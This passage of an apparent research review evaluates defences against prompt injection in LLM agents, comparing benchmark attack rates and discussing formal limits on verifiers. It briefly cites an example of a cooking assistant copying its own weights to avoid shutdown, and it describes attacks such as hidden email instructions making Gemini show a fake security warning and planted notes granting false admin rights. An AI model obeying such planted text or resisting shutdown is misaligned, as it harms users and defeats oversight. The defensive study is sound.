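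Another language model wrote that invoice. AutoDojo has this model propose an injection, tells it how many user tasks the injection subverted, and asks for a better one, for six rounds per goal. The results for agents running GPT-4o-mini, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
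| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| DRIFT (plan, with a model as judge) | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Progent (rules on calls) | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| ROPE (origin of arguments) | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| CaMeL (plan and labels) | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An adapted attack can score lower than the fixed one because AutoDojo must return a newly written injection, even if the old one worked better.

Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to something the agent would read, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". The adapted attack succeeded against PIGuard in 54% of such cases, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. Progent and DRIFT resisted the attack better on these requests, often because they allowed the agent only to read, which also prevented it from doing the tasks the user wanted done. Only 4 of the 57 tasks were of this kind, so the percentages are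 rough.

### Could deterministic enforcement fail in the same way?

Narisetty and colleagues warn that the field may be repeating the mistake it made with filters. Researchers have tested CaMeL, FIDES and Progent mostly against attacks that predate them, and the same kind of evidence once made filters look strong. An adaptive attacker could persuade a model to widen a policy, get hostile text labelled as trusted, talk the user into approving something, or pursue their own goal through calls the policy permits.

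Ma and colleagues are more confident in CaMeL and ROPE, arguing that rewording an email can't help an attacker as long as the policy is correct. Both designs check where the arguments of a tool call came from, and rewording an email doesn't change its origin.

The two views are compatible because they concern different parts of the system. If a proof excludes an action and its assumptions hold, s(x) is zero for every x, so the average equals the maximum and a fixed test can't make the design look safer than it is. Where the outcome depends on a model's judgement, a gap in the policy or a wrong label, a fixed test can mislead as badly as it did for filters. Consistent with this, adapted attacks more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT, which uses a language model to judge instructions while the agent runs. Against CaMeL, neither kind of attack succeeded more than 1.8% of the time on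 any of the five models. All of CaMeL's failures were in the travel tasks, where, as Garby and colleagues note, AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when the agent merely quotes a hotel review.

Still, AutoDojo's attacker is weaker than the one in most threat models, because it doesn't know which defence is in place and gets only six rounds. Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks against Progent and DRIFT on a cheaper policy model than the one they used in the final test, so the reported rates are lower bounds. AgentDojo checks for particular actions and phrases, which makes it poorly suited to finding leaks through timing or the choice between two harmless messages. Garby and colleagues found the leak in CaMeL's interpreter by studying how it handles labels.

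### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo may also overstate how well designs that plan first work. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and all of them require such changes. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. The agent also has to follow some instructions it finds, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so it can't succeed by ignoring all outside instructions.

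An undefended agent running GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks. With DRIFT it completed 30%, with Progent 7% and with CaMeL none. The other three models in the main comparison also completed none with CaMeL. Li and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL's fixed plan, but Ma and colleagues, who left CaMeL out when they used AgentDyn, point out that it needs extensive policies written for each environment, and either could explain the result. Progent had difficulty choosing permissions among so many tools, and over a long task it eventually blocked nearly all the useful ones. Li and colleagues had also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the tests don't show how many more tasks the agents would have completed with a few approvals.

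In Li and colleagues' tests, Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had the best balance, completing 55% of the tasks and obeying 9% of the attacks. They suggest that such training may be the more practical defence. But they measured the 9% using a fixed attack template, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. Narisetty and colleagues cite a 96% success rate for Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on the same defence.

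ROPE did better than the other system-level designs when Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn's tasks. It lets the agent plan as it goes and blocks a call only when a sensitive argument, such as a payee, comes from untrusted content. With GPT-4o-mini, task completion fell from 47% with no defence to 43% with ROPE, and adapted attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 37% to 25%. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

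### Tokens, policies and approvals

The largest drawback in most of these tests is that agents complete fewer tasks, but protection also uses more computing. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. In their own tests, Progent needed roughly 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model writes the policy and may revise it after every tool call. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, although Shi and colleagues had found almost no reduction with GPT-4o. FIDES adds a model call whenever the planner needs something from hidden data, and Costa and colleagues haven't optimised this.

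Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL needs a set for each environment, and FIDES needs code around the tools to label what they return. Progent avoids most of this work by having a model write the rules, but that is why it makes so many model calls, and the model can get the policies wrong.

Finally, these designs can make more work for the user, because the system usually asks her to decide when a policy can't settle whether a call is acceptable. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. At that rate, an assistant that makes 200 updates a day would send Michelle 12 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. She may soon stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Tasks that depend on a stranger's message, such as adding meeting requests to a calendar, produce the most requests, and in those tasks an attacker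 may have written the text she is approving.

Progent's two settings give a rough idea of how much this matters. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when every expansion was allowed and never when a person reviewed the expansions. But those attacks used the fixed template. An attacker who expects Michelle to click "Allow" would make the request look like part of her task, as the invoice did for PIGuard.

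## Is there a mathematical limit to what a verifier can certify?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that better engineering can't make a verifier perfect, because old theorems about computation rule it out. The theorems are correct, but how much they matter for Michelle's assistant depends on whether its verifier has to be right about every possible program or may refuse to certify the ones it can't decide.

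### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. If such a program D existed, someone could write a program G that takes the code of any program p and uses D to find out whether p halts when given its own code as input. G would then loop forever if D answers yes and halt if D answers no.

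When G runs on its own code, it loops forever if D outputs "halts" and stops if D outputs "doesn't halt". D is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

Turing's proof rules out a single procedure that can decide for every program whether it halts, but many individual cases are easy. A program that only prints a greeting halts, and one that only repeats an empty loop doesn't. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop.

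In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, fall outside the theorem and are decidable.

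A verifier can sometimes prove a claim about an agent's behaviour by checking its program's text. For example, if the program can send mail only by calling `send_email`, and its text doesn't contain `send_email`, then the program never emails an outsider.

### Solve a puzzle, then send the mail

Most claims that nobody can verify AI systems rest on one construction, which Pérez-Acle credits to Alfonseca and colleagues. Take any program M that may or may not halt, and write this plan for Michelle's assistant:

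1. Run M.
2. If M finishes, email the mailbox to an outsider.

The plan contains no other email, so it breaks the address rule exactly when M halts. A verifier that always finished, accepted every safe plan and refused every unsafe one would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle describes a plan, only a few lines of code long, that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The plan is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. When Pérez-Acle wrote, the conjecture had been neither proved nor disproved, and nobody had found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Pérez-Acle ran the plan for a million steps, enough to examine every even number up to 2,000,004, and saw no violation. A similar plan based on the false claim that every square is below one million performed the forbidden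 action at step 1,001.

Michelle's assistant has no reason to run either plan, and a verifier could refuse both without inconveniencing her.

### What evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle studies verifiers that judge a program from its code. The programs are written in a language that can express any computation, and they can run for any length of time. A rulebook is a finite rule that backs each of its verdicts with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. For instance, a certificate that a program sends a forbidden email could be the number of steps after which it does so, which the machine would check by running the program for that many steps. One rulebook lists permitted programs and another lists forbidden ones. Pérez-Acle asks whether either list can be complete without containing errors.

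| Requirement | Can a rulebook cover every violation? | Can a rulebook cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: the program never performs the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: it publishes the same things whichever value a secret has | No | No |
| Response: it eventually answers every request | No | No |

The row for safety follows from the puzzle construction. Running a program exposes any forbidden email it sends, but a thousand harmless steps don't rule out a forbidden email later.

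Confidentiality is harder because a program can leak a secret by publishing nothing. Suppose a program publishes "Hello" if Michelle's seed round has closed, but has published nothing after a million steps if the round is still open. Pérez-Acle's observer sees what the program publishes but not when, so the two outputs will match if the program eventually publishes "Hello". If it never does, the missing output reveals that the round is open. Comparing two finished runs is enough to expose a leak, but these runs may never finish.

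No finite period of observation can show whether a program satisfies or violates the response property, which requires that every request eventually gets an answer. A program that has answered a thousand requests may never answer the next one, and a request that has gone unanswered for a year may get an answer tomorrow.

More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that a rulebook can cover a category of visible behaviour exactly when some finite record of events establishes that a program belongs to it. He or she therefore advises writing requirements about something a program visibly does, such as calling an audit tool before it writes anything. This advice is of limited help with agents because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs. A record can establish that the assistant called the audit tool for one email, but Michelle's guarantee has to hold for every email an attacker could send.

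### The safe program that every rulebook omits

Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook for safe programs omits at least one safe program, and shows how to construct it. The program, q, contains its own code and searches the rulebook for a certificate that q is safe. If it finds one, it performs the forbidden action.

Suppose the rulebook had such a certificate. Then q would find it and perform the forbidden action, which would make the certificate false. A sound rulebook has no false certificates, so the search never succeeds. This means q never does anything forbidden and is therefore safe, although the rulebook can't certify it.

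If the code that checks the certificates is n bits long, q is about n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers whose code ran from 64 to 409 characters, and the constant was between 938 and 949 characters each time. None of the checkers certified its q. A developer could add q to the rulebook as a special case, but the enlarged rulebook would omit another program.

### The cost of a time limit

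Real systems stop a program after some number of steps T. A verifier can then settle all three requirements by running the program in a sandbox for T steps, as long as it has to check only a fixed number of requests. Pérez-Acle proves that a verifier that is always right can't do much better.

The proof uses a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". A verdict that arrives well before step T is therefore wrong, so a verifier that is never wrong must take T steps on this program, up to a constant factor.

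Pérez-Acle tried this on eight verifiers with eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The verifier that ran the program for the whole limit was right each time. The other seven were wrong each time, including one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that refused everything. The last one's error was harmless, because the program it refused would have done nothing.

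A real computer is finite, so every question about it has an answer that a machine could compute in principle. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations, and once it returns to an earlier one, it repeats the same cycle forever. But 100 bits already allow about 10^30 configurations, which would take about 40 trillion years to check at a billion per second.

### How often does the problem arise?

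These theorems concern the worst case. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden action, and most of those did so within the first few steps.

Running each program for eight steps exposed all the unsafe programs with four instructions, but missed 30.2% of those with 24 instructions. Raising the limit to 16 steps reduced the share of unsafe 24-instruction programs missed to 2.9%, and raising it to 32 steps reduced it to 0.2%. A limit of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and 128 steps missed none.

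For confidentiality, a longer test did not remove all the errors. Pérez-Acle compared what each program had published after a fixed number of steps for two values of a secret. At every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps, the test wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle checked the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps. In all of them, the program published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret but at different speeds, so one sequence was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

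Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. Random sequences of instructions don't resemble the code that an agent writes, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a real verifier would get stuck. An attacker can also make a program outlast any fixed test by having it count down from a large enough number before it does anything forbidden. A short trial run is therefore a poor basis for accepting a program that an attacker may have influenced, even though it would catch nearly all the random ones.

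### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

A separate argument concerns prompts instead of programs. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every harmful prompt. The paper defines guardrails broadly, to include prompt filters, restrictions on tools and approval procedures. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

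The proof depends on the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text x, which is called the Kolmogorov complexity of x. A very short program can output a million copies of the letter "a", but a program that outputs a million random letters usually has to contain almost all of them.

The argument runs as follows:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts. Adding a harmless sentence about the weather to a blocked prompt produces a longer prompt that the policy should block too.
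2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some blocked prompt x has no program of n bits or fewer, and it then outputs x.
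4. The search program has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. The rest of it has a fixed length. If that is 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole search program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output x, although the checker had accepted a proof that any such program needs more than a million bits. A checker that accepts only true statements therefore never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

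This is essentially Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, applied to blocked prompts. It shows that the checker can't prove certain true statements. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system output harmful information.

That conclusion does not follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output x, not about whether x is harmful or gets past the filter. In the proof, x is also one of the prompts that the policy blocks as unacceptable.

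A filter that blocks every prompt makes the gap obvious. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the proof applies, and for some of them no checker can prove that only long programs output them. Yet no prompt evades the filter. The same is true of a more useful filter that accepts only three fixed requests, such as "summarise my mail". Someone could examine them by hand.

Defining the set as every harmful prompt, including those the filter misses, would make the proof circular. The search program in step 3 would then need to pick out exactly the harmful prompts of each length, and a program that can do that is a perfect filter, which Vassilev wants to show is impossible. The argument also doesn't depend on the prompts being harmful, since Vassilev uses the same proof for the set of all prompts and concludes that there are truths no AI system can verify.

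Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length, and its proof has a further flaw. If programs of n bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt, the statement about program length is false for all those prompts. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't accept the false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

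### How NIST and others read the result

In June 2026 a NIST statement presented the proof as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI systems after release. In it, Vassilev says that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile.

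This is good advice for any defence that has to interpret English, and experiments such as those of Nasr and colleagues support it independently of the theorem. But the claim about all defences is too strong, because the address wrapper is a finite guardrail and no prompt can make it forward a message to an outsider as long as its assumptions hold.

The closest thing to a published reply appears to be Hasan (2026), *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, which extends the argument. Hasan combines an agent's input, its output and the policy into one string x, then proves that, for large n, no sound verifier can prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". Hasan concludes from this that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity.

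There is a similar gap here, because the second half of the combined statement makes it unprovable, while the first half may be easy to prove. For example, a rule might accept any string that begins with 0. Half of all strings comply, including strings of arbitrarily high complexity, so the rule satisfies Hasan's assumptions. A verifier can certify every compliant string by checking its first digit. Similarly, the address wrapper doesn't need to measure an email's complexity.

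Hasan recommends that each action carry its own proof of compliance, as proof-carrying code does. That is a reasonable design, but it doesn't avoid the claimed limit, because an action couldn't carry a proof of compliance if none existed.

### A verifier that may refuse

The puzzle construction and the self-referring programs rule out only a verifier that must accept every safe program. None of these theorems rules out a sound but incomplete verifier, which may reject some safe programs.

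Pérez-Acle states exactly what is possible. Let P be the set of permitted programs, O the programs that the verifier is obliged to accept, and A the programs that it does accept. It needs to satisfy:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A verifier that always reaches a verdict can meet this condition exactly when some set A between O and P is decidable. It doesn't have to settle the status of every program in P. For an assistant, O might contain the plans for users' actual tasks, which need not include q or the Goldbach plan.

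Linux uses this approach for small programs that extend its kernel, admitting only those its verifier can prove safe. The share of safe programs rejected depends on how crude the test is. Pérez-Acle measured this on small models with three to five states, using a test that accepts only models with no forbidden action anywhere, even in parts that would never run. The test never accepted an unsafe model, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

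Another way out is to restrict the language. Suppose Michelle's firm requires plans without loops, and the assistant writes:

1. `emails = fetch_mail()`
2. `sender = latest_sender(emails)`
3. `summary = summarize_emails(emails)`
4. `if domain(sender) == "valleysharks.com": send_email(sender, summary)`
5. `else: show(summary)`

The verifier must prove that no message goes to an address outside the firm. Each step runs at most once, so there are only two paths. If the condition in step 4 holds, the assistant sends one message, and the condition guarantees that the recipient is at the firm. Otherwise it sends nothing. The verifier lets `sender` and `summary` take any value, so the result covers every email an attacker could write.

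Nobody can write the Goldbach plan in this language, because searching through all even numbers requires an unlimited loop. Turing's proof therefore doesn't apply. It could apply if the tools include a shell, because a plan could then put the loop inside a shell command.

Suppose the assistant now adds a step that sends the summary to an outsider if the summary's length is less than zero. A length is never negative, so the plan is still safe, but a verifier that assumes any condition might hold will reject it. Michelle loses nothing in this case, but a similar rejection can block a useful plan whose safety depends on a fact the verifier doesn't take into account.

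A verifier can also handle some loops. If Michelle wants the assistant to reply to every colleague who wrote this week, the verifier can check the body of the loop once, for an arbitrary email. If the body sends mail only after testing the address, the rule holds however many emails there are. The proof that the step count never exceeds 50 covered runs of any length in a similar way.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

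Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, describes a trilemma in which a verification procedure can have any two of the properties sound, general and tractable, but not all three. "General" means that the procedure certifies every system that meets the requirement (completeness) and that its certificates cover all inputs. "Tractable" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

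Gumbau Mezquita argues for a closely related trilemma among soundness, completeness and tractability. For a verifier of loop-free plans, the options look like this:

| What the verifier keeps | What it gives up | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Speed | It works out which combinations of conditions can occur |
| Soundness and speed | Completeness | It assumes that every branch can run, and refuses some safe plans |
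| Completeness and speed | Soundness | It accepts any plan that does nothing forbidden in a few trial runs |

A plan with 30 independent yes-or-no tests has 2^30 (about a billion) combinations of answers. Solvers often avoid trying them all, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every plan.

If plans may contain unlimited loops, no verifier can be both sound and complete, however long it runs. Agarwal lists soundness and generality as achievable together by giving up only speed, but also notes that the problem is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. A verifier for those systems cannot achieve both.

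For most of the designs tested on AgentDojo, giving up completeness is the sensible choice. A verifier that misses unsafe plans provides no guarantee, and one that takes years is useless to Michelle. She can see when an action is refused and can sometimes work around the refusal, for instance by approving the action herself. FORGE is incomplete in this way, so it blocks some harmless emails.

Both trilemmas also cover certifying the AI system itself, which is harder than checking a plan. Agarwal cites a proof that even simple properties of a common kind of neural network are NP-complete to verify, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proofs about agent frameworks avoid having to certify the model because they hold for any action it returns. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), though broadly pessimistic about verification, concedes that the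 results don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify, only that the prospects for a general procedure are limited.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that considering only finite systems doesn't remove the problem. Checking a single finite system is always possible, but can take too long. Checking a requirement across all finite hardware configurations is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can do it for every requirement. A particular requirement can still have a short proof that covers all configurations, as the address rule does.

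Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite their own code, and proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next change will preserve a given safety property. The result matters for an agent that can turn itself into any program. It matters less if the agent can't alter the wrapper or the monitor, because the proof then doesn't depend on the agent's code. An organisation that lets an agent modify the protected part can reject any change submitted without a machine-checked proof, though this would also block some harmless improvements.

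A programming agent can't do its work with loop-free plans, since it has to run code that nobody has analysed. A runtime monitor avoids the halting problem because it doesn't have to predict what the code will do. It can let the Goldbach program run for as long as the firm will pay for the computing time, and block the email if the program tries to send it.

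## Can a guarantee cover what the agent intends?

If a rule forbids an email whatever its purpose, a monitor can block it without information about why someone wrote the program sending it. But many harmful actions are ordinary ones, such as paying an invoice, that are harmful only because of someone's purpose.

### Two payments with the same record

Suppose Michelle's firm lets her assistant pay invoices, and the assistant makes this call:

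`pay("Harbour Print", account_7731, 4800)`

The firm has never paid Harbour Print before. In one run, Michelle ordered leaflets from the company and asked the assistant to pay for them. In the other, a fraudster set up Harbour Print, nobody ordered anything, and instructions hidden in the fraudster's email led the assistant to pay. The monitor records the firm's balance and the day's spending, which are the same in both runs.

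The argument that no verifier can tell these payments apart has two premises:

1. The verifier computes its verdict from the action, its arguments and the recorded state, and from nothing else.
2. Two runs can agree in all of these although one payment serves the user and the other serves a fraudster.

Therefore, the verifier accepts both payments or refuses both.

If the verifier accepts them, the fraudster gets £4,800, and if it refuses them, the honest printer goes unpaid. A verifier can still stop every fraud, but only by refusing every payment that a fraudster could have brought about with the same record.

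How often the second premise holds depends on what the record contains. If the firm adds a field for who requested the payment, the two records differ, and the verifier can refuse the fraud and allow the honest run. But the fraudster can then phone Michelle and convince her that the firm owes the money, so that she requests the payment herself. If the firm also requires a purchase order, the fraudster needs a colleague who will write a false one. Each new field makes fraud harder, but the honest run and the fraud can still differ only in something the record leaves out, such as what a person has in mind.

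### What an audit can establish

Hospitals have the same problem with patients' records, which US law lets a physician use for treatment but not for every purpose. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) consider a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that he owns. They count an action as for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose. An auditor can therefore work out which actions would best serve treatment and compare them with the actions in the log.

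In the example, the X-ray alone gives a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the private practice has to run a further test, which works 80% of the time. If the auditor sees in the log that the physician sent an X-ray that had already given a diagnosis, that is a violation, because the best plans for treatment don't include that step. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was right for treatment, but a physician who only wanted the fee would have sent it too.

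An auditor can therefore use the log to refute a claimed purpose but hardly ever to confirm one. Tschantz and colleagues are not very troubled by this, since a physician who passes the audit is at worst doing "the right things even if for the wrong reasons". *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) adds a check on whether the user can still achieve the declared purpose, but this doesn't establish the user's actual purpose either.

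Even refutation is less reliable for AI agents, because it assumes that the agent planned well. In the tests of FIDES, GPT-4o often made unnecessary tool calls, and an auditor using this method might mistake one for evidence of a hidden purpose.

### Strangers, users and models

The Harbour Print fraud began when a stranger planted text. A dishonest bookkeeper could make the same payment to a company he secretly owns, and a model with its own aims could choose a payee that serves those aims.

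*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the following cases separately. In indirect prompt injection, planted text leads the agent to act outside the user's task. In direct prompt injection, the user asks for something the developer's instructions forbid, such as a company's pricing algorithm. In an attempted jailbreak, the user asks for something the agent should refuse to everyone, such as help with a biological weapon. In what the paper calls agentic misalignment, the goal comes from the agent itself. The paper's example is a cooking assistant that copies its own weights to an outside server to avoid being shut down.

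The guarantees from earlier sections differ in which of these they cover:

| Guarantee | A stranger plants text | The user means harm | The model has its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address rule, or containment verification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FIDES's rule about trust | Yes | No, because the user's request counts as trusted | No, until untrusted content enters the conversation |
| FIDES's rule about readers | Yes, for direct flows | Only for data that tools read | Yes, for direct flows |
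| Fence theorem | Yes, for leaks | No, if the request itself asks for the leak | No, if the model writes the plan |

Containment verification covers all three because the proof allows for every action a model could return. Costa and colleagues assume instead that the user's messages, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. By default, FIDES also labels the user's message as public, so a bookkeeper who types a secret into his request can have the agent send it out. The fence theorem in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* assumes that the attacker can't influence the plan. Relative security permits whatever the plan releases, including a leak that a dishonest planner wrote into it.

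Policies that a model generates from the user's request have a similar gap, since a harmful request can produce a policy that permits the harm. All four guarantees in the table also depend on the honesty of whoever writes the firm's standing rules.

### The confused deputy

Even a program with correct code can do damage on behalf of the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write, and the billing information was lost.

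The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for each file. A check on file names wouldn't have fixed this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate access to it. The company's rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file cannot pass a capability for that file.

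Instead of judging intent, software can check whose authority a request uses. Siu and colleagues describe an employee who can't open the salary database and asks an agent that can open it to show everyone's pay. If the agent acts with the employee's permissions instead of its own, the request fails whether the employee is curious, malicious or mistaken.

Capabilities help less against planted text. In Hardy's compiler, fixed code determined which file each output went to, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each output. An agent's model has no such fixed code. If it holds a capability for Michelle's mailbox, a stranger's email can lead it to use that capability for the stranger, so the software around the model must control which steps receive capabilities, as the designs with a quarantined model do.

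### Who asked, and does the action fit the task?

Since no monitor can read intentions, designers check things that usually go with good ones. Siu and colleagues point out that deleting a file can be routine cleaning or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and for what purpose. They call an action secure in its context if it meets four conditions:

- **Task alignment.** The agent may pursue the user's objective, and its run so far serves that objective.
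- **Action alignment.** The new action serves the objective too.
- **Source authorisation.** The instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation.** Information flows only where permissions allow.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that security benchmarks should use the same four conditions, because a benchmark that evaluates only the action leaves out what makes that action legitimate.

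Source authorisation needs an exception, because a user may tell the agent to follow a recipe from a website. Siu and colleagues' formula therefore accepts an instruction from any source if the resulting action serves the task. But action alignment already requires every action to serve the task, so the source condition excludes nothing further. In one of their examples, a recipe page contains an instruction for a shopping assistant to pay with the card ending in 9876. They count this as a breach because only the user should choose the card. But paying by card serves the shopping task, so the formula classifies the action as secure. Giving each field of a call its own permission would avoid the problem, because the recipe could then determine the ingredients but not the card.

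The condition also requires someone to identify which texts acted as instructions. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that looking for influence isn't enough, because legitimate evidence also influences an agent's behaviour.

Software can more easily check which channel a request came through. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) notes that a model can't verify a claim of authority in text it retrieves from memory. An external monitor blocked the forged channels tested in that paper and calls outside the agent's permitted scope, but it could not settle whether a request from a genuine channel authorised a particular action. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a malicious document plants a note in the agent's memory that Alice has temporary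 administrator rights. The note doesn't affect a monitor that looks up her rights in the firm's own directory.

Whether an action fits the task is harder to check because it usually takes a model's judgement. Siu and colleagues would not let a cooking assistant look up the user's medical records before suggesting recipes, but a user with a nut allergy might welcome it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attacker can adapt to the model that does the checking, just as to the agent itself. And if the task is to pay the month's invoices, the payment to Harbour Print fits it in both runs.

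Michelle's approval of the exact call shows only that she agreed to those arguments. Harbour Print could still be dishonest, and the approval offers no protection if Michelle herself is committing the fraud. Requiring a second person's approval helps against a single dishonest user, but a convincing enough invoice could deceive both people.

### Harm from permitted steps

An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent exposes a sensitive file through two steps that may each serve its task. It copies the file into a code folder and later runs `chmod -R 777` on the folder, which lets every user of the computer read and change the folder's contents.

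A rule against making a folder readable by everyone after copying a sensitive file into it would not stop an agent that opens the folder first and then copies the file. It is better for the firm to forbid the result, a sensitive file that everyone can read. The monitor tracks each file's label and permissions, works out the state that the next action would produce, and refuses the action if that state is forbidden. As long as the starting state is acceptable, the file stays protected whatever the order of the steps. Costa and colleagues write that FIDES could check such conditions on the whole history of actions, although the policies in their paper check only the latest action.

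A payment budget can limit the harm without ruling it out. If the firm allows at most £500 per payment, the fraudster can still collect £4,800 in ten payments. With a further cap of £1,000 a day, this takes five days. In general, a daily cap of c limits the loss over d days to c × d, whatever anyone intends. A fraudster can get around a lifetime cap on each new supplier by registering several companies, so the firm needs a cap on the total it pays to all unchecked suppliers.

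Another remedy is to limit which permissions an agent can combine. If one agent can add suppliers and another can pay them, neither can both add a fake supplier and pay it. A solver can confirm that no agent holds both permissions, but the same email might mislead both agents, particularly if they run the same model. The analysis therefore has to cover what the agents can do together. Siu and colleagues' framework does not cover agents delegating tasks to each other.

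These rules can exclude any harmful result that someone can define in terms of the record, but they don't help with one that nobody has defined, such as losing a client after twenty slightly rude replies, each sent to an approved address.

### Harm through words alone

Some attacks need no forbidden tool call. TechBriefly (2025) reports that the researcher Marco Figueroa hid instructions in an email, formatted to be invisible to the reader. When a user asked Google's Gemini for a summary, Gemini falsely warned that the user's password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call. Google had seen no evidence of attackers using the method and was strengthening its defences.

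Gemini read an email and displayed a summary, as the user had asked. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) calls this kind of attack "response manipulation": planted instructions control the answer but leave the sequence of tool calls unchanged. A monitor that records only tool calls therefore produces the same record for an honest summary and a false one. FIDES normally does not check answers, although it can apply a policy to them. Such a policy could remove phone numbers that come from untrusted text. That would have made this warning harmless, but not one that told the user to search the web for a fake support line.

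The planted text doesn't even have to contain an instruction. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads, in one of them, that leading experts consider the paper the best in its field. They propose a requirement called judgement integrity. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on request q after reading document d, and let d ⊕ δ be the document with some text δ added. Then:

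J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every δ that is irrelevant to the task

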